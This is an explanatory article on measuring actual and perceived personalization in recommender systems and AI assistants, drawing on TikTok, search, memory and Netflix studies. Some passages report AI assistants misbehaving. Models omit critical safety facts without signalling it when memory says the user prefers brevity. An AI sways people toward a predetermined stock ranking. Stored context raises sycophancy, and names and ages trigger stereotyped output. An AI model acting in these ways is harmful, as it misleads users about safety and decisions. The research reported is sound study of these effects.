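# Measuring perceived and actual personalization in recommender systems and AI assistants

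## What personalization is, and the three things that can be measured

Personalization means adapting a system's output to information about the person using it. Recommender systems do this when they choose which books, films, products or posts to show someone from a catalogue too large to browse. AI assistants such as ChatGPT do it when they use stored information about the user, often notes from earlier conversations, to answer a request. Anyone evaluating such a system has to ask three questions, which often have different answers: whether the output depends on the user, whether that dependence helps, and whether the user believes the output is personalized.

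ClickZ's *Welcome Back, Mr. Lesbian!*, by a columnist who ran personalization at the bookseller Barnes & Noble, describes a customer who thought the company's home page was personalized when it was not. Around 1999, he bought a book about lesbianism from the website as a present for his sister. When he came back a week later, a drop-down menu of 50 subjects on the home page had "Gay & Lesbian" already selected. He took this as an assumption about his own life and complained until the matter reached the chief executive. Someone had set the menu to pick its default at random each time the page loaded, so any given subject came up about once in 50 visits.

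An assistant can also adapt to its user without showing it. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five language models about 100 everyday decisions and varied only what each model had in memory about the user. Adding one line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers raised the share of answers missing a critical fact from 4–16%, depending on the model, to 12–64%. Between 78% and 96% of those incomplete answers gave no sign of the omission. For example, when asked whether to fly or take the train to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with that line in memory recommended the train without laying out the trade-off. Other language models graded the answers and no human users took part, so the study did not measure whether users would notice the omissions.

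### Three separate quantities

*Actual personalization* is the degree to which a system's output changes because of information about the particular user. It is a property of the system and does not depend on anyone's opinion. This definition differs from some others in the literature because it is a matter of degree. *Mitigating Issues With/of/for True Personalization* (Oinas-Kukkonen, Pohjolainen and Agyei, 2022) calls a service that merely inserts the user's name "fake" personalization, output fitted to a group of users "weak", and output fitted to the individual "strong". Under the definition used here, inserting a name is also actual personalization, but a very small amount of it.

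*Benefit of personalization* is the improvement in a stated outcome over the best version of the system that treats all users alike:

benefit = average outcome with personalization − average outcome with the best generic version

The figure can be negative. It also has no meaning until someone states the outcome, such as purchases, hours watched, sound decisions or satisfaction a month later. The saved line about short answers may well please a user who likes them but also lead the assistant to omit a safety warning.

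*Perceived personalization* is the user's judgement that the output was fitted to them. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and interviews. It differs from liking the output. *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) separates perception, which is whether the user notices some aspect of the system, from evaluation, which is whether that aspect matters to the user. The paper measures perception separately because personalization may be more apparent to some users than to others.

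*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a predetermined ranking, and rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the participant's demographics and values, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants recognized the personalization, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or higher in quality. In the experiment in *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), 29 older adults read health stories written by a language model. They rated the personalized stories 0.58 points higher on relevance, though only eight explicitly identified the personalization.

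| Case | Actual | Benefit | Perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookseller's random menu | No | No | Yes |
| Saved preference for short answers | Yes | No, if the outcome is complete information | Most incomplete answers gave no sign |
| Health stories fitted to older readers | Yes | Yes, if the outcome is rated relevance | 8 of 29 identified it |
| Stock advice framed around the listener | Yes | None detected, if the outcome is ratings of the AI | Yes |

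By definition, no row can have a benefit without actual personalization, since a system that ignores the user cannot beat the best such system. An outcome can still improve because people believe that a generic output was made for them. An evaluator who never checks whether the output was personalized will then record the effect of that belief as a benefit of personalization.

### How recommenders and assistants adapt

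Some recommender systems ask users for ratings, but many infer taste from behaviour. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lists subscriptions, clicks, likes and dislikes, and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item) as behaviour that systems use. Knijnenburg and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the system predicts how much the user would appreciate each item in the catalogue and shows the items with the highest predictions. It makes these predictions by comparing the user's preferences with the features of the items or, in collaborative filtering, with the preferences of other users.

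The simplest form of collaborative filtering looks for similar users. If Ana and Ben have finished the same nine crime series and Ben has finished a tenth, the system offers the tenth to Ana. This works badly when two people have few items in common, as most pairs do when the catalogue is large.

Matrix factorization gets round the problem. Picture a table with a row for every user, a column for every film and nearly all the cells empty. The method gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers until a simple calculation reproduces the filled cells as closely as possible. The same calculation then fills in the empty cells. A common version is

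predicted score = b(film) + p(user) · q(film)

where b is the film's general appeal, p and q are the two lists, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A user with the list (0.9, 0.1) gets 0.74 from a film with the list (0.8, 0.2), and 0.18 from a film with the list (0.1, 0.9). Nobody decides beforehand what the entries stand for, although one may turn out to track something like a taste for violence. The term b is the same for every user, so only the product is personal.

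Other models process a viewing history in chronological order and predict the next item, much as a language model predicts the next word. After a parent plays three cartoons, such a model may recommend a fourth, even if the account's history is mostly thrillers. Firms with less data often personalize for groups of customers. Iyengar, Park and Sisodia (2026), in *Customer Prototypicality and the Effectiveness of Segment-Level Personalization*, studied a retailer that turns each customer's record into a list of numbers, sorts customers into three value tiers and targets its messages by tier.

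An AI assistant usually uses the same model for everyone, and the text accompanying each request is what differs. The simplest way to personalize the assistant is to include a user profile in the prompt. The survey in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) reproduces two of the questions from ChatGPT's settings: what traits the assistant should have, and whether it should know anything else about the user.

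Assistant memory writes such a profile automatically. The system saves short notes during one conversation and adds them to the model's input in later ones, without changing the model itself. Users can ask for a note, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found no explicit request behind 96% of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 95%, for 7,051 memory updates.

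Fine-tuning shifts the model's weights towards one person's preferences by continuing its training on that person's ratings or writing. Engineers can instead leave the assistant unchanged and train a separate reward model, which predicts how the person will respond to each of several candidate replies and picks the best one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an attempt to personalize persuasive messages using prompts, fine-tuning and a reward model. It also reports several studies in which a strong generic message persuaded nearly as well as a personalized one.

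### The right comparison

Those studies could not have found this if they had compared the personalized message with no message. Recommenders need a similar comparison. In an invented example, 2 in every 100 visitors to a shop's home page buy something when the page recommends nothing, 9 when it shows everyone the week's bestsellers, and 10 when it shows each visitor a personal selection. The personal selection appears to add 8 sales when compared with the empty page, but showing everyone the bestsellers would add 7 of those, so the benefit of personalization is 1. The bestseller page is a popularity baseline, a recommender that shows everyone the items most people are choosing at that time. Researchers have used one to judge Netflix's recommendations. The baseline must use current popularity because last year's bestsellers would be a weak comparison and exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

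Everything except the personalization should also stay the same, including the wording around the recommendations. In a field experiment, Iyengar and colleagues separately randomized whether a message had "for you" or generic wording and whether its items came from the retailer's algorithm or an overall bestseller list. Among high-value customers, "for you" wording with algorithmic recommendations raised the response of people typical of their tier and lowered the engagement of people at its edge. The pattern was similar with bestsellers. They explain that the wording leads customers to expect items that fit them, and the items may or may not meet that expectation. A test that changed the wording and the items together could not have separated the two effects.

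An assistant's equivalent of the bestseller page is the generic answer, which is its reply to the same request when it has no information about the user. Comparing a personalized answer with no answer at all would count everything the model knows as a benefit of personalization. A personalized answer can have no advantage over the generic one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer written with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without it in 41.9%. Cahyono also controlled for the length of the memory by comparing a description of the user's traits with three irrelevant lines.

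The two versions also have to run over the same period. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent with each session whether or not it personalized its responses. Before-and-after ratings from the personalized group alone would have made personalization look effective.

### Li's experiments on sender and recipient

Cong Li (2016) asked whether tests of personalized messages should be based on what the sender did or what the recipient perceived, which earlier studies had often left unclear. Li ran three experiments at the University of Miami, which Jones (2015) retold for marketers in *Web Personalisation is more complicated than you thought*. People addressed by their real name were no more interested in what was on sale than people addressed as "Dear Consumer", while people addressed by someone else's name lost interest. Li also knew participants' favourite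 holiday destinations in advance and showed them a web page advertising that kind of holiday. Naming the favourite destination made no difference to their interest.

Li concluded that the recipient's perception may not match the sender's process, since some recipients took a personalized message for a generic one and others took a generic message for a personalized one. The holiday advertisement suggests that a generic message can feel personal when it is about something the reader already cares about. Messages that people perceived as personalized had better effects, whether or not Li had personalized them. Yang, Vindolet and colleagues (2023) later used this distinction in a review of research on robots, *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction*.

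*It Is All in the Name* (2016), a separate study of personalized advertising, similarly found that perceived personalization statistically accounted for the effects on attention and on attitude to the message. However, this kind of analysis can get cause and effect backwards, because people who like an advertisement may decide afterwards that it was meant for them. Sham experiments avoid this problem by assigning the belief: researchers tell people that a generic output was made for them.

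Li's experiments show that the sender's process can't stand in for the recipient's perception, but they don't show that actual personalization has no effect. Chu and Li (2025; Qiqi Li, not Cong Li) pooled 53 experiments and found personalized advertising generally more persuasive than generic advertising. Most likely, tailoring a message to its reader usually but not always makes it feel personalized, and much depends on which facts the sender uses. De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker (2022), in *Let's get personal*, found that using a person's interests, location or age made a social media advertisement feel more personalized than using gender, life events or referrals from friends.

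### Why the difference matters

Users can only correct an adaptation they suspect. Of the 20 ChatGPT users in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 15 knew that information could carry over between conversations, and 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Someone who has forgotten that they saved a preference for brevity has no reason to check it when an answer about a generator leaves out the carbon monoxide warning. Suspicion may not be enough, since participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues noticed the tailoring and still moved towards the AI's ranking.

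Designers may be tempted to work on perception alone because it costs less. Jones recommends this, suggesting that firms might spend less and earn more by making pages seem personal. ClickZ's columnist drew the opposite lesson from the angry customer and advises sites to make clear when changing content is not chosen for the individual. Actual personalization can also go too far. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalized systems, includes tests for over-personalization, in which an assistant keeps returning to the same preference, brings up private facts in the wrong setting, or uses personal details when the question doesn't call for them.

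Data protection law applies to the data a system holds, regardless of what the user believes about it. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the ChatGPT memories they examined contained personal data as defined by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and 7% contained specially protected data such as health information. Complaints are a poor guide to such cases because they come from people who perceive personalization. A regulator that relied on complaints would have heard about the bookseller's menu but not about the missing warning. Users can check for themselves because the regulation gives them a right to a copy of their data. Dash and colleagues could study the memories only because participants had used this right.

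## Testing how much the output depends on the user

The basic test of actual personalization is to make the same request as two different users, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. For a search engine the request is a query, for an assistant it is a question, and for a video feed it is opening the app. The results may differ because of personalization or by chance, since many systems vary their output even when the same person asks twice. An evaluator therefore also compares the results for two identical users and subtracts that difference from the difference between the two different users.

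In an invented example, researchers open two accounts on a video app and have both watch exactly the same videos. Of the next 100 recommendations, the twins have 70 in common. Accounts with different histories have only 40 in common. It is tempting to conclude that 60% of the feed is personal, because 60 of the 100 videos differ. But 30 would have differed anyway, so the histories account for 30 points:

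personalization = overlap between identical users − overlap between different users = 70% − 40% = 30 points

One pair of twins is not enough, because if some pairs share 60% of their videos and others 80%, a five-point gap between two different users could easily be chance. The result also holds only for the histories tested, since two people who both like cooking may get similar feeds even from a system that personalizes heavily.

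### Controlling for noise

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, applied this method to Google and Bing. To test whether gender mattered, they created a male account, an account with the gender "other" and two identical female accounts, and treated any difference between the two female accounts as noise. All the accounts searched at the same moment, through the same data centre and from neighbouring internet addresses, because results can vary with each of these. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because a Google search affected the results of later searches for about ten minutes. For example, someone in Boston who looked up "hawaii" and then the clothing chain Urban Outfitters also saw the chain's shops in Hawaii.

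The researchers then had 200 Google users and 100 Bing users run 80 searches each while pairs of fresh accounts ran the same searches. A real user's results differed from a fresh account's more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. Google personalized results mostly by location. In separate experiments with new accounts, age, gender and search history changed the results no more than noise did. These measurements date from 2012 and 2013 and are too old to describe search today, but researchers have since used paired fresh accounts as a control on other platforms.

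Noise is a much bigger problem on TikTok, whose "For You" feed consists of recommended videos. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran pairs of automated accounts in which one account took an action, such as liking posts, while the other only scrolled. In 11 control scenarios, both accounts only scrolled, and 66–70% of the posts in their feeds still differed. Without these controls, almost any comparison would have looked like evidence of heavy personalization.

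After correcting for noise, Boeker and Urman found that following a creator changed the feed most. Liking posts and watching them for longer had smaller effects of similar size. The user's location mattered more than the language setting. The difference between feeds dropped sharply around most weekends, which they attributed to software updates. Their correction was rough in this respect, because they smoothed out the drops by averaging the values on either side.

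### Three ways to get the data

Researchers outside a company cannot rerun its recommender on a user of their choice, but they can run audit accounts, whose behaviour is scripted. They can also ask people to request their histories from the platform and donate them. Or they can clone an account by giving several new accounts the same history, then make each behave differently.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
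|---|---|---|
| Audit accounts | Which actions change the output | How much personalization real people get |
| Donated histories | What real people saw, often over a long period | What the same people would have seen with a different history |
| Cloned accounts | What one account would have seen had it behaved differently | How the system treats people with many interests and less consistent habits |

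An audit can also miss personalization if its accounts don't express a preference clearly enough. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts, ten trained to look left-leaning, ten to look right-leaning and five with no history. In a pilot, the accounts passively watched large numbers of partisan election videos, but TikTok's recommendations showed no meaningful political personalization. The researchers then changed the training and checked whether each account's recommendations reflected its intended leaning before relying on that account.

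Tests with real accounts can reveal that a system uses information the researchers did not think to include in scripted accounts. Hannák and colleagues sent all their volunteers' searches through one internet address, but Google still returned shops near where individual volunteers lived, so it must have gotten their locations from another source.

### Donated histories on TikTok

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used TikTok histories donated by 347 people. It examined the first 1,000 recommended videos for each of the 220 people who had seen at least that many. Nobody can replay a real person's feed with a different history, so the study used a rule to guess which videos TikTok had personalized.

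The rule labels a video "exploit", meaning that TikTok was acting on a known interest, if it meets any of seven conditions. For example, the video may come from the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or share a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user liked or watched to the end, or with any video the user had earlier saved as a favourite. All other videos are labelled "explore", meaning TikTok was trying something new. Before applying the rule, the researchers removed hashtags that creators attach to almost everything, such as #fyp, and grouped hashtags with similar meanings.

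Slightly more than half the videos in real feeds met the rule. To estimate how many would meet it by chance, the researchers shuffled videos between users, so that one person's 300th video might become another person's 300th. After shuffling, 20% still met the rule. Subtracting that 20% from 50% gave the lower end of their estimate that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30–50% of the first thousand videos.

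But a shared hashtag doesn't necessarily mean personalization. During a football World Cup, TikTok might show everyone many football videos. If a user watches one to the end, the rule will label as "exploit" the next 50 videos with the same hashtag, even if every other user is getting them too. Shuffling only partly corrects for this. The donors joined TikTok at different times, so a shuffled feed jumps between dates and loses each week's trends as well as the personalization. The 20% is therefore probably too low an estimate of chance.

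The researchers had another baseline that still includes the effect of trends. Five bots watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. Each went through 1,000 videos within the same few weeks, and 31% of their videos met the rule. Subtracting that figure leaves only about 20% of real users' videos. But TikTok may have personalized the bots' feeds too, in which case 31% is too much to subtract.

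Vombatkere and colleagues also checked how often a video labelled "exploit" for one user would get the same label in the same position in other users' feeds. On average, it would not get that label in 83% of the other feeds. That is roughly what chance would produce, since about 80% of videos in the shuffled feeds also failed the rule, so it is not strong evidence that the videos were chosen for particular people.

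The rule can also miss personalization. TikTok might recommend a user's first gardening video because people with similar tastes enjoyed it. If the video shares no hashtag or creator with anything the user has watched, the rule will label it "explore". Vombatkere and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give only a lower bound in some cases and that they had no record of TikTok's reasons for its recommendations. Their 30–50% figure is better read as an estimate of how often a feed returns to familiar subjects than as the share of videos TikTok chose because of the user.

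Their finding about what drives personalization has a similar weakness. The quarter of users with the most "exploit" videos had liked 14% of what they saw, compared with 3% in the bottom quarter, and the researchers concluded that liking was one of the main drivers. But three of the seven conditions involve liked or favourite videos, so someone who likes more videos would get more "exploit" labels even from a feed that ignored likes. Boeker and Urman's experiments are better evidence that liking matters, because they changed what an account liked and compared it with an otherwise identical account.

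### Cloned accounts and the "Not Interested" button

Researchers can clone a user's viewing activity onto a new account. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages that the TikTok app sends to the company's servers when someone watches or skips a video. They then rewrote those messages to look as if they came from a new account and sent them again. TikTok treated the new account as though it had watched the same videos.

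To check that this worked, they trained one account on cooking videos, cloned it four times and requested the next 200 recommendations for each account without telling TikTok whether anyone had watched them. The clones and the original got similar shares of cooking videos, far higher than the shares for three accounts with no history.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching every one on the topic and skipping the rest. A baseline account skipped everything. The trained accounts' feeds quickly filled with videos on their topic. Videos about sports betting, for example, made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. The baseline figure may be slightly low, because the account also skipped videos on the topic, which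 signals disinterest.

Kaplan and colleagues then cloned the trained accounts and had the clones reject the topic. Some skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and marked each one "Not Interested", an option found only in the Share menu or by long-pressing a video. In a preliminary test with cooking, clones that kept watching the topic got 30.5% cooking videos, compared with 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking, even though the clones watched each video before marking it, which TikTok could have taken as a sign of interest.

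The researchers repeated the experiment five times for each topic. Both methods reduced the unwanted videos, and the button did significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again while their clones continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its clone.

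| Topic | Share of feed at baseline | Share after showing interest | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The experiment shows that TikTok can override an earlier rejection when someone gives in and watches a few videos on the rejected topic. It does not show that rejected topics come back on their own, because a relapse in this sense requires renewed watching. Still, a person trying to stop gambling may need the rejection to last precisely when they give in and watch.

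The relapse counts are less certain than the main result. Each compares only two accounts, and the statistical test treats the 200 videos in a feed as independent. Videos on the same topic may appear in clusters, so two identical clones could differ by more than the test allows for. ChatGPT, which sorted the videos by topic, also missed about a fifth of the cooking videos that human raters identified, so the true share of cooking videos was probably higher.

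The scripted accounts were also far more persistent than most people. They focused on one topic, rejected it every time and never moved on to a new one that might have replaced it. Many users believe the button does not work, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that a measurable reduction can still be smaller than users expect.

### Swapping the user of an assistant

With an assistant, the evaluator can ask the same question for each user, but has to control any other information the assistant may use. *Offscript* (2025) lists four ways in which the leading assistants let users personalize them: written instructions, past conversations, a choice of style, and personal details such as name and occupation. To test the effect of past conversations, the evaluator should keep the other three the same. The evaluator should also ask each question several times, because language models normally generate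 text partly at random, so their answers vary even for one user.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* compared answers from real accounts with answers from a model that had no information about any user. In the study, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted the same 13 questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. When asked to name five companies the user might like, the model without user information included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in the real accounts. On all nine questions that asked for recommendations, answers from real accounts varied more than answers from the model without user information.

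Personalization probably explains some of this, but the comparison cannot show how much. The blank answers came through the developer interface, while the users' answers came through the chat apps, which may add their own instructions. New accounts in the same apps would have been the equivalent of a twin. Some participants also did not start a fresh chat for each question. Four of the 32 usable conversation links that the researchers checked contained earlier conversation.

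In a second test, the same paper avoids the difference between apps by simulating users on the blank model, putting either a stranger's past conversation or an invented profile before each question. With a past conversation, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten blank runs on 23% of 514 factual questions. Another ten blank runs would also have produced some new answers, so the added text does not account for all of the 23%. The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash is harder to attribute to chance, since every simulated user scored lower than every blank run.

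Adding any text to a question can change the answer, whoever the text is about. A good control is to give the model another user's history. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) did this on five tasks from LaMP, a set of tests for personalized language models. On four of them, the difference between using the right person's history and a random person's was no larger than the variation between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Comparing only against no history could have made the effect of extra text look like personalization.

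*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) shows the same problem with sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user too readily. GPT-4.1 Mini's tendency to agree rose 4% with real past conversations and 5% with synthetic ones, so the effect did not depend on the particular user. For Llama 4 Scout, the increases were 25% and 15%, so the user's own history may have mattered more. Stored user profiles had larger effects on some models, with increases of 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

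### Changing only a name and an age

A swap can also reveal that a system uses information it has no good reason to use. *Biased or Personalized?* had ChatGPT and DeepSeek build 800 websites, half of them personal pages and half online shops. The requests were identical except for the user's name and age, and each was sent in a new chat with no memory. The researchers used 20 names with ages, such as Emily, 24, and Robert, 71. They made ten websites for each combination of person, model and task so they could compare the differences between groups with the ordinary variation between websites.

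The models invented stereotyped hobbies and skills. In a sample of 60 personal pages by DeepSeek, all 15 for older men listed woodworking and all 15 for older women listed knitting or crochet, and no other group's pages listed either. Men got 29 of the 35 dark blue pages. The code also differed, though many users never look at it. DeepSeek's online shops averaged 5.45 files for men and 4.31 for women. Age had no consistent effect on the amount of code, since ChatGPT wrote shorter personal pages for older people and DeepSeek wrote longer shops for them.

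These results show that the models respond to a name and an age given at the start of a request, but the models may respond differently when they learn the same facts gradually. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) presented ten personas to language models using six kinds of cue, including names, explicit statements and conversations written by real people. Which groups the models appeared to treat differently depended on the cue, and real conversations led to different conclusions from names or explicit statements. An evaluator who wants to know how an assistant treats older users should therefore test several cues, including realistic conversations.

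### Storing a fact and using it

Reading an assistant's saved memories or asking it what it knows about a user doesn't show whether that information affects its answers. For example, an assistant can correctly say that a user is allergic to peanuts and still recommend pad thai with crushed peanuts when the user asks for a Thai dish.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured this gap by testing the same preference in two ways. For a user with a pollen allergy, the "Know" test asked, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test asked for a location and packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning allergies. To pass it, the answer had to take the allergy into account better than an answer from the same model with no memory. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its verdicts largely agreed with those of human raters. The main measure was the share of remembered preferences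 that the system also acted on:

utilization rate = preferences that pass both tests ÷ preferences that pass the Know test

The researchers tested 1,000 preferences from 50 invented people on 16 systems. Some were language models that read the whole conversation history, and others used separate memory software to store and find facts. The best systems acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. GPT-4o mini acted on 16.3% when it read the whole history and 54.6% when it used the memory program Mem0.

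Recall depended heavily on how the user had revealed the preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of the preferences that users stated outright, but only 49.0% of those they mentioned in passing, for example in an email they wanted the assistant to polish. Systems were especially poor at acting on health and therapy preferences, although they recalled therapy preferences better than any other kind.

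The Act test seems to have some noise of its own. One memory program, Zep, recalled only 2.3% of the preferences users had mentioned in passing but passed 10.8% of the corresponding Act tests. Some of its answers may have suited the user by luck, or a preference may have influenced an answer even though the system could not state it when asked. Comparing two answers generated without memory would show how often an answer passes by luck.

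Feng and colleagues also investigated why systems fail to use the information they have about a user. They took 722 cases in which Mem0 had passed the Know test but failed the Act test, and gave the model progressively more help. Supplying the original conversation containing the preference fixed 30.7% of the failures, so in those cases Mem0 had not found the right conversation. Its search can find a stored conversation about allergies when the user asks about allergies, but may miss it when the user asks for help planning a picnic. In another 53.0%, the model failed when given the conversation but succeeded when the researchers stated the preference directly, so it had not inferred the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, the model failed to follow even a direct statement of the preference.

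An evaluator can test whether a stored fact affects an answer by removing that fact and asking again. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without a single memory. A language model judges whether the memory changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky, for instance because it revealed something private or applied a preference too widely. If the memory made no difference, the effect counts as neutral.

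The evaluator also has to decide which parts of the answer should change. *Memadapter* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers its user is a cardiologist. When the user asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant can reasonably use technical terms and leave out the introduction. But if the user asks which treatment a patient should have, the recommendation should depend on the patient and stay the same when the evaluator removes the user's profession from memory.

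## Measuring what recommenders gain over showing everyone what is popular

For years, many researchers tested personalized recommenders against popularity baselines that did not reflect what was popular at the time. Correcting the baseline can shrink the apparent benefit of personalization or reverse it.

### Building a fair popularity baseline

Most recommender research is done offline, using records of what people have already rated or bought. Researchers hide some of each person's choices and score a recommender on how many it correctly predicts from the rest. The usual popularity baseline counts how often each item appears in the visible records and recommends the most frequent ones to everyone.

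*A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems* (Ji, Sun and Zhang, 2020) identifies two faults in this method. First, the totals cover the whole period of the data, which may be ten or twenty years. An old film with 5,000 ratings, only 20 of them from the past month, ranks above a new film with 900, all from the past month, even though someone visiting today is more likely to pick the new one. Second, the list can include items that did not exist when the user was active. If a user rated their last film in 2011, the baseline may recommend a film from 2013, and that guess can never be right.

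To see how much this mattered, they used film ratings from 1995 to 2015 in MovieLens, a public dataset. They hid each user's last rating and tested the 29,431 users whose last rating fell in the final five years. When they ranked films by all-time rating totals, a list of ten included the hidden film for 4.6% of users. When they counted only ratings from the month before each user's last one, the figure rose to 8.5%, an improvement of 83%. Three other measures of accuracy improved by 71–77%. Counting only the previous month corrects both faults, because an unreleased film has no ratings from that month.

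Ji and colleagues also tried a version that looks back six months and gives recent ratings more weight:

score = Σ e^(−m) × (ratings in month m), for m = 1 to 6

Here m = 1 is the most recent month, and each earlier month counts about 37% as much as the one after it. This weighting did about as well as the one-month count. Both versions show everyone the same films at any one time.

The best period for counting popularity depends on the items. Jing, Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Capturing Popularity Trends*, compared several periods on three datasets. Three months worked best for films on the Chinese review site Douban and for home and kitchen goods on Amazon, but for Amazon's video games, counting over twelve months produced a match for the most people. An evaluator should choose the period using earlier data and test it on later data.

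They also built a model called PARE, which predicts what will be most popular next month and recommends it to everyone. It uses each item's recent popularity, its age, the time of year and details such as a film's director. The time of year helps because romantic films, for example, get the most attention in February and December. The table shows the share of people whose list of ten items contained something they later chose.

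| Method | Douban films | Amazon video games | Amazon home and kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-time popularity | 4.2% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Recent popularity, best period | 17.4% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| PARE | 19.9% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| Best personalized model | 12.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Best mix of PARE and a personalized model | 22.5% | 18.1% | 13.9% |

Personalization appears to triple the hit rate for films when the baseline is the all-time list, but appears to lower it when the baseline is the three-month list. For video games, the personalized model does much better than the popularity baseline, which Jing and colleagues attribute to more varied tastes. The test sets were small, with 560 choices for Douban and 376 for home goods, so the near tie on home goods could easily be due to chance.

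The mixed models did best on all three sets, which suggests that both popularity and personal taste influence what people choose. The Douban result therefore probably shows that the personalized models had too little information about what was popular at the time, and it doesn't show that personalization is useless for films. A good personalized system would include recent popularity, so a fair test would measure how much personalization adds to it.

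The older baseline lasted partly because researchers thought it was fair. Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, explains that they wanted every method to learn from the same training data, so they gave the popularity list all of it. Sun reviewed 88 papers from the field's main conference between 2020 and 2022 and found that 59% split their data without regard to time. This also gives personalized models an unfair advantage over real systems. A model may learn from 2014 data which films appeal to the same people, then "predict" a choice made in 2011. Correcting only the baseline would not fix this problem. The cleanest solution is to replay events in order and let every method use only what was known at the time.

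In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach questioned whether newer neural recommenders improved much on traditional ones. Offline tests can only partly show this, because they score a system on how well it predicts what people chose at the time, including things they would have found without help. They give no credit for recommending a film that someone would have loved but never came across. To measure what recommendations add, researchers have to change what people see or model what they would have done otherwise.

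### The Netflix study

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. It uses 35 days of viewing in February and March 2025 by about two million US subscribers, who could choose from about 7,000 films and series. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

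The difficulty is that Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway. If someone who loves dating shows watches a recommended dating show, the recommendation may have made no difference. The study separates the two influences with a model of choice. Each day, a viewer picks one title or watches nothing, and each title has a score:

score = match with the viewer's history + bonus for being recommended

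The match works much like matrix factorization, except that the viewer's list of numbers comes from what they have watched so far and changes as they watch more. The bonus differs by title and by position on the home page, with separate values for the large banner at the top, the top 25 titles and the top 100. The scores then give the probability of each choice:

P(title) = e^(score of title) ÷ (1 + sum of e^(score) over all titles)

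The 1 stands for watching nothing. In an invented example with only two titles, a thriller scores −1 and a comedy −2. The viewer has a 24% chance of watching the thriller, a 9% chance of watching the comedy, and a 67% chance of watching nothing. Recommending the comedy adds a bonus of 1 to its score and raises its probability to 21%. Of the 12 points it gains, about 9 come from days when the viewer would have watched nothing and 3 come from the thriller, so total viewing on Netflix rises by only 9 points.

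To estimate the bonuses, the researchers needed to compare similar people who had received different recommendations. Some of these differences arise because Netflix's system shows titles partly at random to learn from the results. The estimates depend on assuming that, once the model accounts for the viewer, the title and the viewing history, the remaining differences in what people see are as good as random.

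### Checking the model with an experiment

Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a five-week randomized experiment with a control group and eight experimental groups of about a million users each. In each experimental group, Netflix showed more titles from one category, such as series or unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of other titles. The researchers could then see what users watched instead when those other titles became less prominent. If those titles lost 100 plays and a particular drama gained 20, the drama's diversion ratio was 20%. They calculated a similar ratio for people who stopped watching altogether.

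They fitted the model only to the control group and used it to predict these ratios. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results and explained 73% of their variation. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the home page. The changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine experiments, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change.

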